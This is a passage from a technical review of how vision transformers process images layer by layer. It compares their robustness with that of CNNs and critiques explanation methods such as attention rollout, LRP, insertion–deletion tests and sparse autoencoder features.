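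The size of the pieces is another possible explanation. The network was a ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide. The pieces were 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide, so none matched the patch grid, and shuffling them created new edges inside the patches. Qin and colleagues kept the content of each patch intact, so their shuffling tested arrangement more cleanly. Repeating the feature count with pieces of 32 by 32 pixels, which match the patch grid, would help separate the effect of arrangement from that of the new edges.

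When pictures are unfamiliar, the middle layers of a network can also hold useful information that is harder to read at the end. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared linear probes across the layers of a ViT-B on four datasets. It used accuracy after fine-tuning, which ranged from 99.2% for photographs of flowers to 89.6% for pictures with speckle noise, as a rough measure of how close each dataset was to the pretraining data. The final layers worked well for the closest datasets, but middle layers became more useful as the difference increased. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), a related paper, reports that the hidden units of middle-layer MLPs gave the best results when the difference was large. Earlier layers may therefore still hold the information needed to identify the class even when a change to the image greatly disturbs the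 end of a ViT.

### Robustness that begins before objects

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP differs from the standard one mainly in its early layers, even if adversarial changes do their greatest visible damage in late layers. They compared standard CLIP with FARE, a version fine-tuned on adversarial images, and replaced the standard model's parts with FARE's one after another, starting at the input.

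Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches into tokens, with FARE's version raised robustness on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention sublayer of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later parts added little. The embedding layer computes weighted sums of the pixels in one patch at a time, so it cannot recognise an object spread over several patches. FARE's version strengthened broad shapes and shading and weakened fine detail, where much of the adversarial change lies.

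The first attention sublayer became less responsive to the picture in FARE than in standard CLIP. Nie and colleagues compared the sublayer's output for a plain white picture with its output for 500 random photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in standard CLIP. FARE's CLS token attended heavily to bright, blank areas, where a small pixel change makes little relative difference.

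The researchers always started at the input, so the experiment cannot rule out that changing later parts alone would also help. Their own defence also supports early intervention. It smooths the picture, adds a fixed vector in the first block, and leaves CLIP's trained weights unchanged. Across 16 classification benchmarks, it improved average robustness by 4.4% and accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10.8% compared with FARE. FARE's changes to deeper layers tended to reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, and on a dataset of flowers they also reduced robustness.

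The shift that Islam and colleagues measured is largest in late layers, but changing the first layers can prevent much of the damage. Neither depth marks where the target concept forms. A small disturbance may enter through the patch embedding, grow over several blocks, and affect a concept such as "sphere" only near the end.

Robust training can also change the depth at which simple content appears. Nie and colleagues found that the first block of FARE resembled no layer of standard CLIP, while standard CLIP's early blocks resembled roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models. They infer that the robust models extract edges and textures later. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on pictures with coarse and fine distortions. This changed its attention and how its prediction developed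 across layers, but did not fundamentally change its sparse features. A ViT may therefore become more robust while keeping much the same concepts, some of them at different depths.

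## Whether self-attention or training explains the difference from convolution

Adversarial fine-tuning can change the early layers of a ViT without changing its architecture. So when a ViT and a CNN respond differently to the same change, self-attention is only one possible cause. The two networks may have been trained on different data or with different recipes, and they usually differ in normalisation and in whether they reduce spatial resolution in stages. Most of the evidence for attention comes from work in 2021 and 2022, when few comparisons controlled for all of these differences.

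### Hiding and shuffling patches

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches of ImageNet pictures. They tested DeiT-S, a small ViT trained only on ImageNet with strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures), and a ResNet-50 of about the same size. With half of each picture missing, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while the ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing.

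The final features also changed less in the ViTs. With half the picture missing, their correlation with the features of the full picture was 0.77 for the larger DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. Attention maps suggest that this is because later layers of DeiT-B attended mostly to the visible patches, although early layers attended to all of them. A convolution applies the same filter weights to every picture, so it can't skip a black patch like this. DeiT models also kept more of their accuracy than CNNs when the researchers shuffled the patches.

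The mechanism is plausible, but the test favours the ViTs. The black squares lined up with the ViTs' patch grid, so the visible patches contained no black pixels, while the CNN's filters processed sharp new edges around every square. The DeiT recipe also includes Random Erasing, which deletes rectangles from training pictures. DeiT-S was therefore trained on images similar to those in the test, whereas Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet-50 as trained without augmentation.

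Their results for noise, fog and other corruptions show how much augmentation can matter. They used an error score on which AlexNet, an early CNN, gets 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and DeiT-S 54.6, but training ResNet-50 with an augmentation method called AugMix lowered its score to 65.3, closing about half of the gap. When the researchers trained both architectures without augmentation on pictures with altered textures, the order reversed, with ResNet-50 scoring 77.3 and DeiT-S 84.0.

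### Comparisons with more similar training

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared ViTs with more closely matched CNNs. These were BiT models, which are enlarged ResNets pre-trained on the same large dataset, ImageNet-21k, with a similar schedule. On corrupted images, ViT-L/16 had an error score of 45.5, while a BiT with more parameters had 58.3. Training still differed in some ways, since the ViT used dropout and a different optimiser. Paul and Chen credit both pre-training and self-attention for the ViT's robustness.

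The ViT did not have the same advantage with backgrounds. In one test, each object appeared on a background from either its own class or a random class. The random background lowered accuracy by 6.8 points in the ViT (from 88.5% to 81.7%) and by 4.6 points in the BiT (from 81.2% to 76.6%). This drop is a better measure than overall accuracy of how much a network relies on the background, such as the water behind a bird. Paul and Chen conclude that the ViT handles backgrounds better because its accuracy is higher in both cases.

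Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that changing the pre-training data could change whether ViTs or ResNets were more robust. After pre-training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, ViTs were less robust to corruptions and to artistic versions of objects than ResNets of similar size, and larger ViTs did no better than smaller ones. With the 12.8 million pictures of ImageNet-21k, most ViTs became more robust. With the larger JFT-300M, they beat the ResNets on most corruptions and gained more from added size.

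The ViTs had self-attention both when they fell behind and when they led, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. It may help only after a ViT has learned the local patterns that are built into convolution. More data can teach a ViT these patterns, and a better training recipe may also do so. DeiT-S has essentially the same architecture as these ViTs and also trained on 1.3 million images, yet it was more robust to corruptions than Naseer and colleagues' ResNet-50.

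Adversarial changes gave a different result. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size. Changes computed for one architecture rarely caused errors in the other, even when both were trained on JFT-300M, and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points in the ResNets and 0.6 in the ViTs. Architecture therefore affects which pixel changes a network amplifies, whatever the training data. But the changes computed for ViTs followed the borders between patches, which points to the patch embedding at least as much as to attention.

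Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT with the same recipe. They also improved the ResNet-50 step by step:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 38.8% |
| with the DeiT recipe | 79.0% | 43.9% |
| and channel reweighting | 79.8% | 50.1% |
| and another way of shrinking the grid | 80.2% | 52.1% |
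| ViT-S with the DeiT recipe | 79.9% | 58.0% |
| Swin-T | 81.3% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 59.1% |

The original ResNet-50 was 19.2 points behind ViT-S on corrupted pictures. The recipe closed 5.1 points of that gap and the two design changes closed another 8.2, leaving 5.9. Most of the gain from the design changes came from channel reweighting, which averages each channel over the whole picture and uses the result to strengthen or weaken channels. Like attention, this gives a CNN weights that depend on the picture, but it doesn't let one position attend to another.

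Zhou and colleagues suggest that self-attention accounts for the remaining gap. The last two rows make this doubtful, because ConvNeXt has no self-attention yet had the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures, while Swin has self-attention and did worse than ViT-S. ViT-S did keep a slightly larger share of its accuracy on clean pictures than ConvNeXt, but the difference was less than one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues think Swin's windows are the problem. Softmax weights must sum to one, so attention must still give weight to something in a window that contains only background.

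### Attention as grouping and as a filter

Zhou and colleagues also suggest that attention could remove noise by grouping tokens. Tokens with similar content attend to each other and become more alike, and averaging within each group cancels much of the noise. To test this, they fed random noise to a ViT and estimated the number of groups at each block from the similarities between tokens. The number of groups and the size of the activations caused by the noise fell together over the middle blocks. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank mainly where the network reduces the size of its feature grid and levelled off between those points. But pure noise contains no objects to group, so the drop in groups may only mean that all the tokens were becoming alike.

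*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) describes the same averaging in terms of frequency. Low-frequency content, such as the layout of a lake and its shore, varies slowly across the picture, while high-frequency content, such as ripples on the water, changes from one position to the next. If four neighbouring tokens have the values 6, 4, 6 and 4 in one channel, the low-frequency part is a constant 5 and the high-frequency part alternates between +1 and −1.

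An attention head takes an average with positive weights. If the values at successive positions alternate between 4 and 6, a head with equal weights returns 5 at every position. This removes the ripple, so the head is a low-pass filter. A convolution can also have negative weights. With weights −1, 2 and −1, it turns each 6 into 4 and each 4 into −4. This removes the constant level of 5 and makes the ripple four times as large, so this convolution is a high-pass filter.

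The skip connection then adds the attention output to the original tokens, giving 11, 9, 11 and 9. The ripple is still 1, but the constant level is now 10, so the ripple has shrunk from a fifth of the constant level to a tenth. After three such blocks it would be a fortieth. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that this dilution is inevitable in deep ViTs. According to the paper, skip connections, MLPs and additional heads can slow the dilution but not reverse it, because they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor.

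That conclusion seems too strong for trained networks, because several heads together can do what a single head cannot. If one head copies each token and the next linear map subtracts a second head's average, the four tokens become 1, −1, 1 and −1, which leaves only the ripple. Park and Kim measured the frequencies in a trained ViT and found that attention sublayers usually reduced high-frequency content, while MLPs increased it relative to low-frequency content. In the early layers, however, attention increased it too. Attention therefore behaves most like convolution at the depth where the ordered view places colours and edges.

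The filtering account predicts that CNNs and ViTs are sensitive to different frequencies, and experiments support this. When Park and Kim added random noise at one range of frequencies at a time, high-frequency noise did more harm to a ResNet and low-frequency noise did more harm to a ViT. Ghiasi and colleagues removed high-frequency content from images and found that CNNs depended on it more than ViTs did. Park and Kim trained all their networks with the same DeiT-style recipe, so augmentation probably doesn't explain the difference they found.

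They then infer that attention favours shape, which is mostly low-frequency, and convolution favours texture. Patch size may explain part of this difference. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ViTs with 32-pixel patches classified by shape more often than ViTs with 16-pixel patches, even though both use the same attention mechanism. Patch size mattered more than model size.

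### Stages

Plain ViTs also have no stages, unlike most CNNs. Park and Kim removed single units from a trained ResNet and a trained Swin and measured accuracy. In the ResNet, removing a 3 by 3 convolution reduced accuracy more in early stages than in late ones, and more at the start of a stage than at its end. In Swin, removing an MLP reduced accuracy most at the start of a stage, and removing an attention sublayer reduced it most at the end. In both networks, the pattern repeated with every stage. Two blocks at the same fraction of total depth may therefore respond differently just because one begins a stage and the other ends one.

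The CKA maps of ResNet and Swin both showed blocks of similar layers that matched their stages. Swin has these blocks even though it uses attention, so the more even similarity across the layers of a plain ViT may come partly from its lack of stages. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found groups of correlated layers in plain ViTs, although Park and Kim cite them for the claim that plain ViTs have no such blocks. Stages probably make the borders between groups sharper and determine where those borders are.

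Park and Kim also replaced convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, one at a time, and trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-100. The effect on accuracy depended on where the attention was in the network. Attention in the last stage raised accuracy considerably, and a single attention sublayer at the end of the second stage also helped, but two or more in the third stage lowered accuracy.

In a ViT trained on the same dataset, attention limited to 5 by 5 neighbourhoods worked better than attention over the full 8 by 8 grid. Park and Kim conclude that attention helps because its weights depend on the image, and that its long range hinders it. But CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, and long range may be more useful in larger ones.

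### Normalisation and learning from a CNN

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) studied how networks combine evidence from different parts of a picture. They divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest were blurred. They then removed squares from these sets and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the confidence. A high count means the evidence adds up gradually, so losing one square does limited harm.

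| Network | Average number of subsets per picture |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters | 3,090 |
| ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters and batch normalisation | 673 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 |
| Swin-T with smaller windows | 4,276 |
| Swin-T with smaller windows and batch normalisation | 943 |
| DeiT-S | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a CNN | 468 |

ConvNeXt has no attention, but on this measure it resembles the transformers. Smaller filters or windows lowered the count by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, with the batch normalisation common in CNNs lowered it by almost another 80%. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. They found that a few channels then had much larger activations than the rest, so hiding the square that drives one of them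 could remove much of the evidence at once.

The last two rows show an effect of training. DeiT-S had 81% fewer subsets after being trained to imitate a CNN, although it still used attention and layer normalisation.

The large differences between the networks' averages may depend on a minority of pictures, because a set of n squares has 2ⁿ subsets and a few large sets can raise an average considerably. ConvNeXt-T had about ten minimal sets per picture, with an average of six squares per set. Ten sets of exactly six squares have only 640 subsets altogether, so the average of 5,360 subsets must come largely from pictures with bigger sets, or from counting some subsets more than once.

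Normalisation had less effect on which parts of a picture the networks used. Jiang and colleagues found the pixels that mattered most to one network, showed only those to another, and measured the second network's confidence. The networks still clustered by family. With batch normalisation, Swin stayed with the other transformers and ConvNeXt with the other ConvNeXts. So attention may still influence which parts of a picture a network uses. But the ConvNeXts also clustered apart from the older CNNs, so other features of the design must matter too.

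The choice between batch and layer normalisation also cannot explain Paul and Chen's results. Their BiT models used group normalisation, which behaved much like layer normalisation in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but the BiT models were still less robust than the ViTs.

### Smooth and uneven change with depth

These experiments mostly compare outputs. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, an unreviewed preprint, compared what happens from layer to layer. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbour at layer A and looked up how near that neighbour was at layer B, where rank 1 is the nearest. For N pictures, the information imbalance is approximately

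Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank at B of the nearest neighbour at A

With 10,000 pictures, an average rank of 1,000 gives 0.2. A value near 0 means that pictures that are neighbours at A are still neighbours at B, and a value near 1 means that their order at B is random relative to A.

The main comparison included three transformers: a ViT trained on labels, DINOv2, and iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel. In all three, the imbalance changed smoothly with the distance between layers. In a ConvNeXt trained on labels, it jumped up and down. The ConvNeXt's imbalance measured from a middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7.

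Mahaut and Baroni then trained a separate linear probe for each of many ImageNet classes at every layer. In ConvNeXt, accuracy for "pizza" reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and later jumped back up several times. Different classes were also easiest to read at different layers. These results fit neither a steady build-up of class information nor a single depth at which classes form.

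The probes had very little data. They were tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, which is only about five images per class, so accuracy can change sharply when one or two images are classified differently. The ViT and iGPT probes had equally little data and gave smoother curves, so small samples are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But when the researchers trained ordinary probes for all classes of three other datasets, ConvNeXt's curves were also much smoother. The uneven curves may therefore exaggerate how much the information about a class varies between layers.

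Training explains part of the unevenness. A ConvNeXt trained without labels, using the method of DINOv3 (the successor of DINOv2), changed more smoothly with depth than the large ConvNeXts trained on labels. So did ConvNeXt V2, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Neither was as smooth as the ViT or the DINO transformers, which leaves some of the difference to architecture. However, the comparison does not isolate the training objective, because DINOv3 uses much more data and ConvNeXt V2 adds a normalisation step.

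For simple content, training mattered more than architecture. Mahaut and Baroni measured the share of each picture's ten nearest neighbours that matched its category of edge density, colour warmth or texture. In early layers, this share was above 48% in all four networks, compared with 15% by chance. In late layers, it fell in the ViT and the ConvNeXt, which were both trained on labels, but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. The ViT therefore behaved like the ConvNeXt, which has no attention, rather than like the other two transformers. Comparing only DINOv2 with ConvNeXt might have wrongly suggested that attention preserves colours and textures.

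### What a fair comparison would need

Mahaut and Baroni altered no feature, so their results cannot show how a change at one layer affects later ones. Wang and Lu did alter the same backgrounds in both families and found similar lock-in depths, but their ViT and ResNet differ in much more than attention. A fair comparison would start from one design and change only the step that mixes information between positions. Everything else that usually differs would need a control:

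| Usual difference | Control |
|---|---|
| Training data and objective | Train every network from scratch on the same pictures and task |
| Augmentation, optimiser and imitation of another network | Use one recipe for all, then repeat with a second recipe |
| Normalisation | Use layer normalisation throughout |
| Stages | Give every network the same blocks and grid sizes |
| Patch size | Use the same first layer, and alter regions that do not follow patch borders |
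| Final step | Average all positions instead of reading the class from CLS |
| Model size | Match the number of parameters and report accuracy on unaltered pictures |
| Random starting weights | Train each network several times |

A second training recipe is necessary because one that suits attention may handicap convolution. The final pooling step also affects accuracy. When Park and Kim replaced the CLS token with an average over positions, a ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.7 points with no change to its attention.

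Park and Kim distinguish two properties of attention: its long range and its use of weights that depend on the image. Comparing four versions of the mixing step would separate their effects. Convolution has a short range and fixed weights. Attention within small windows also has a short range, but its weights depend on the image. Full attention has a long range and weights that depend on the image. The fourth version would combine a long range with fixed weights, as in MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention. Training each version three times with each of two training recipes would produce 24 networks.

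The experimenter would then compute the recovery score R after each block for matched Waterbirds pictures, once for the water's location and once for the bird's. If picture-dependent weights are the cause, the two versions with attention should differ from the other two under both training recipes, by more than repeated training runs differ. If range is the cause, the long-range versions should differ from the short-range ones. If training is the cause, all four curves should shift together when the recipe changes.

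The effect of self-attention may also depend on the training recipe. Suppose that under one recipe, the water's location loses control at a depth of 0.50 with full attention and 0.60 with convolution. If the depths under a second recipe were 0.60 and 0.70, attention and training would each shift the depth by 0.10. If both were 0.65, attention would make a difference only after certain kinds of training. This second outcome is a serious possibility, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the advantage of their ViTs on corrupted pictures depended on the pre-training data.

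## What layer-wise explanations can and cannot claim

Heatmaps, a common way to explain an image classifier's prediction, score each part of the picture by how much it contributed. Some methods compute the scores from one layer, while others work back from the class score through all the layers. Users are likely to take the highlighted patches as the evidence the network used. This is risky for ViTs because a token in a late layer may no longer describe only the patch it started from. How much the tokens have mixed at a given depth can depend on training as well as architecture, so a layer that gives a good heatmap for one ViT may give a poor one for another.

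### Attention rollout

The simplest heatmap for a ViT shows how strongly CLS attends to each patch token in the last block. But if the bird's tokens have already absorbed content from the water, strong attention to the bird can bring water into CLS. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced for language models, tries to trace this mixing back to the original patches. Let A(ℓ) be the attention matrix of block ℓ, averaged over its heads, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it is. Rollout starts with R(0) = I and computes

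R(ℓ) = (0.5 I + 0.5 A(ℓ)) R(ℓ−1)

The identity term represents the skip connection. Row i of the final R estimates how much each patch contributes to token i, so the CLS row is the heatmap.

Suppose a network has two tokens and two layers, and every token attends equally to both tokens. All four entries of each attention matrix A are then 0.5. Averaging A with the identity gives a weight of 0.75 to a token's own content and 0.25 to the other's. After two layers, a token's own share is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Rollout therefore estimates that 62.5% of the token's content comes from its own patch and 37.5% from the other.

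The equal weighting is an assumption about the skip connection, and the result depends heavily on it. Raghu and colleagues found that the vector a ViT's skip connection carries is usually much longer than the one the sublayer adds. If the skip connection had a weight of 0.9 and attention had 0.1, the token's own share would be 90.5% after two layers and 64% after 12. The standard formula gives almost exactly 50% after 12 layers.

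Rollout also assumes that tokens mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out. This assumption ignores the MLPs and the value vectors. If a head gives 80% of its attention to water tokens whose value vectors are close to zero, it adds almost nothing to CLS, but rollout still counts the full 80%. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the map is also not specific to a class. It is the same for "waterbird" and "landbird", so it cannot show why the network chose one over the other.

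Rollout still improves on raw attention, agreeing better with the effect of blanking out parts of the input in the original language-model tests. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) appropriately limits its interpretation of rollout to propagation through attention, not how the hidden activations change. On that reading, a bright water patch means that there was a strong route through attention from that patch to CLS, not that water supported the prediction.

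### Passing relevance back from the class score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does begin with a particular class. It takes the class logit as the total relevance and divides it among the activations of the layer before, then repeats this back to the input. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that the total should stay the same at every layer. For a sum z = a + b, the basic rule is

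R(a) = a × R(z) / (a + b + ε)

and the same for b, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a = 3, b = 1 and R(z) = 8, then a receives about 6 and b about 2. In a layer with weights, each input's contribution is its value times its weight.

The same rule handles a skip connection, with a as the content carried forward and b as what the sublayer adds. Opposite signs are a problem, however, because a small score can then produce large opposing areas in the heatmap. For example, if a = 5, b = −4 and R(z) = 1, the rule assigns relevance of about 5 to a and −4 to b.

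Attention needs further rules because it multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the picture, so relevance has to be divided between them. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier approaches to this problem. Chefer and colleagues combined relevance scores with attention maps. Ali and colleagues then designed rules for attention and layer normalisation that preserve total relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues refined the treatment of attention in AttnLRP.

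Bakish and colleagues argue that all these methods leave out the position vectors. A ViT's input token is the sum of a patch vector and a position vector, so the rule for sums should divide the relevance between them. If the patch contributes 3 and the position 1, a method that keeps only the patch's share loses a quarter of the relevance. They prove that leaving out position breaks conservation and report that including it improves explanations for both images and text.

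Relevance assigned to a position can show that location mattered, but not that the patch there contained evidence, because the position vector at a given place is the same for every picture. The heatmap of Bakish and colleagues adds positional relevance to patch relevance, so a blank patch could be highlighted because of where it is. It also adds only the positive parts, so the map need not sum to the class score.

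Relevance divides up the score the network produced, so even with perfect conservation it does not predict how much the score would change if the evidence were removed. In the earlier example of repair, LRP would give the removed sublayer a relevance of 3, although removing it lowered the logit by only 1.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers often compare heatmaps by altering the picture. In a deletion test, they remove patches or pixels in order of importance, and the network's confidence should fall quickly if the map is good. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred picture and restore the most important parts first, and confidence should rise quickly. Suppose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 during deletion, and rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 during insertion. The averages are 0.325 and 0.575, and subtracting the first from the second gives a simple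 combined score of 0.25.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, compared their method, GradSkip, with ten others on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They filled the deleted areas in several ways. They also ran the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest values fall on the labelled object. These are some of the results for a base-size ViT:

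| Method | Insertion–deletion, average fill | Insertion–deletion, random fill | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.868 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.861 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.823 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.805 |
| LRP with position | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.614 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.768 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.484 |
| ViT-CX | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.700 |

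LRP with position added outperformed AttnLRP in all three columns, which supports Bakish and colleagues. But it did worse than Chefer and colleagues' older method in the pointing game, so the ranking of the methods depends on the test.

The ranking of explanation methods can also depend on how deleted areas are filled. Finer-CAM scored higher than ViT-CX when Buratti and colleagues filled them with average values, and lower when they used random values, though the maps presumably stayed the same. Both fillings create images unlike those the network saw in training, so its confidence may fall because the filling is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence was removed.

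A ViT allows cleaner deletion because it can process an image with some tokens missing. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) removed patches from the input and kept the correct position vectors for the rest. This avoids artificial edges, but a network trained on complete images may still behave differently when given only a few patches.

Restoring patches in random order did well on insertion tests but poorly on deletion tests. This fits the earlier result that a small ViT still classified 70% of pictures correctly with half of each one hidden. If a ViT can recognise a bird from scattered patches, a high insertion score is weak evidence that the map ranked the most important patches highest. Deletion is a harder test for a map because the patches it ranks highest must contain enough of the evidence to overcome the ViT's tolerance for missing patches.

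The pointing game has a different problem, which is that it can fail a faithful heatmap. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, its heatmap should highlight the water, but that map would fail the test because it misses the bird. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that a sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful one can expose a shortcut people would rather not see. Good localisation is therefore evidence about the network only if there is separate reason to think the network used the object.

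### Which layers to include

Several methods get better heatmaps by leaving out early layers. Mehri and colleagues found that attributions can vanish in rollout-style methods because these methods multiply small numbers layer after layer. One such method gave nearly blank maps for a base-size ViT and did worse than a random map, yet was competitive on a larger model. DecompX does not multiply per-layer maps, but its results were still noisy when it started in the early layers and improved when it started later.

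SkipPLUS avoids having to pick a single starting layer. For a network with L layers, numbered from 0, it computes

map = Σ a(ℓ), for ℓ = m, …, L − 1

where a(ℓ) is the heatmap obtained by treating the tokens that enter layer ℓ as the input, and m is L/2 rounded up. With 12 layers it adds six maps, for layers 6 to 11. Mehri and colleagues tried other starting points and found that the first layer and the middle layer stood out. They tested SkipPLUS on three ViTs, two for ImageNet and one for bone X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best on the deletion, insertion and segmentation tests, except that another method was slightly ahead on insertion for the largest model.

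This result doesn't show that the early layers are unimportant. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing the first block harmed a ViT's performance more than removing any other. Early layers may be hard to explain because small errors build up as the attribution is traced back to them. Starting at the middle also means that the map scores tokens at layer 6, so the user has to assume that each token still represents its own patch.

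In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) restrict rollout to a range of layers. A small ViT on a device uses this rollout to select the most relevant patches of a picture, and a large ViT on a server classifies the picture from those patches. In the small model, DeiT-Tiny, attention from CLS was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the object in the middle layers, and drifted towards parts of the background in the last layers. When the researchers varied the starting layer, rollout worked best over layers 7 to 12 for DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base, but over layers 5 to 12 for DeiT-Small, although all three models have 12 layers.

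Layer-selective rollout gave higher server accuracy than either last-layer attention or full rollout. Full rollout's maps fell mostly on the main object. Yet an earlier study had found that patches chosen by full rollout gave lower accuracy than those chosen by last-layer attention, unless the device sent only a small fraction of the picture. The areas around an object evidently contribute to accuracy too.

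This test measures how useful the patches are to the server's network. DeiT-Tiny might rely on a patch of water that DeiT-III-Large doesn't need, in which case sending it wouldn't help. The test suits the task of saving bandwidth, but it gives only indirect evidence of what DeiT-Tiny itself used.

GradSkip keeps all the layers and adjusts how much relevance follows the skip connection in each. Let G be the sum, over all tokens and units, of the absolute value of gradient times activation. For each block, GradSkip computes

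β = G(output) / (G(output) + G(input))

using the gradient at the block's output for both. It sends a share β of the relevance back through attention and leaves the rest with the same tokens. It also gives more weight to heads that have a large gradient or concentrate their attention on a few tokens.

Buratti and colleagues intend this formula to give little weight to attention in blocks that barely change their input, but when a block's output equals its input, β is 0.5, the same fixed share that rollout uses. GradSkip's good scores may therefore come more from how it weights the heads than from β. When the researchers removed the threshold that discards heads with small gradients, GradSkip's score with average fill fell from 0.45 to 0.37, below that of MUTEX.

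The threshold was also chosen using ImageNet's validation set, which supplied the 5,000 test images. The competing methods were tuned too, but GradSkip's lead of 0.02 over MUTEX is still uncertain. The saving in computation is clearer, since GradSkip needs about a fourteenth as much as MUTEX.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

People who label SAE features usually look at the patches where a feature is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested whether those patches also cause the activation. They trained SAEs on each of the 24 layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and used AttnLRP to trace feature activations back to the image. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but AttnLRP traced the activation to spilled pills. According to Han and colleagues, the feature responds when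 such pills appear together with a frowning face.

Han and colleagues tested their method by inserting patches into a blank picture in order of relevance. This restored a feature's activation better than inserting the patches where the feature had been most active. AttnLRP also beat three other ways of finding the relevant patches, even though it came last in the pointing game of Buratti and colleagues. The two results are compatible because explaining an internal feature is a different task from locating an object. Han and colleagues call the patches they find causal, but their evidence comes from insertion into blank pictures and is subject to the problems that such pictures bring.

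Most features were active in roughly the right place. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and marked those whose active patches did not match the relevant ones. They found few such mismatches before layer 9, and those features were active only in CLS. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. So where a feature is active in an image is usually a fair guide to its meaning, but it is less reliable in the layers where objects and scenes form according to the ordered view. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

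Some tokens can be misleading whichever feature is being explained. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens with unusually long vectors in both supervised and self-supervised ViTs, mostly in low-content background areas such as plain sky. They conclude that the network reuses these tokens for internal computation. A heatmap may highlight a patch of sky because its token stores information about the whole picture, not because the sky matters. This might account for some of the late drift towards the background that Im and colleagues saw in DeiT-Tiny, though they did not test it.

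Darcet and colleagues trained ViTs with a few extra tokens, called registers, that the network could use for this purpose. The long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to get a similar effect without retraining, by finding the neurons that create the long vectors and editing their activations. It is harder to judge whether every ViT needs such a remedy. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) classes the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so their presence doesn't show that a model needs registers, and one has to examine how they differ from other tokens.

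These storage tokens also complicate replacement experiments. If some of the water patches in a bird picture hold information about the whole scene, replacing them changes more than the water's local content. A high recovery score would then overstate how much the water itself matters. An experimenter could check for this by repeating the replacement but leaving out the tokens with the largest norms.

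*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* shows how a ViT's design can undermine a test as well as a heatmap. For each class, the method asks a language model for 25 concepts and uses CLIP to estimate where each one appears in the picture. It then looks for directions W such that

activations ≈ S Wᵀ

where S holds the concept maps. On a ResNet-34, removing the most important concepts had a large effect on the prediction, with a deletion score of 0.902. Higher is better here, unlike in the deletion tests on pixels. On ViT-B/16 the score was only 0.02. Among the concepts that missed their place on the ViT, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and "cold blooded" landed on the rock and water around a crocodile.

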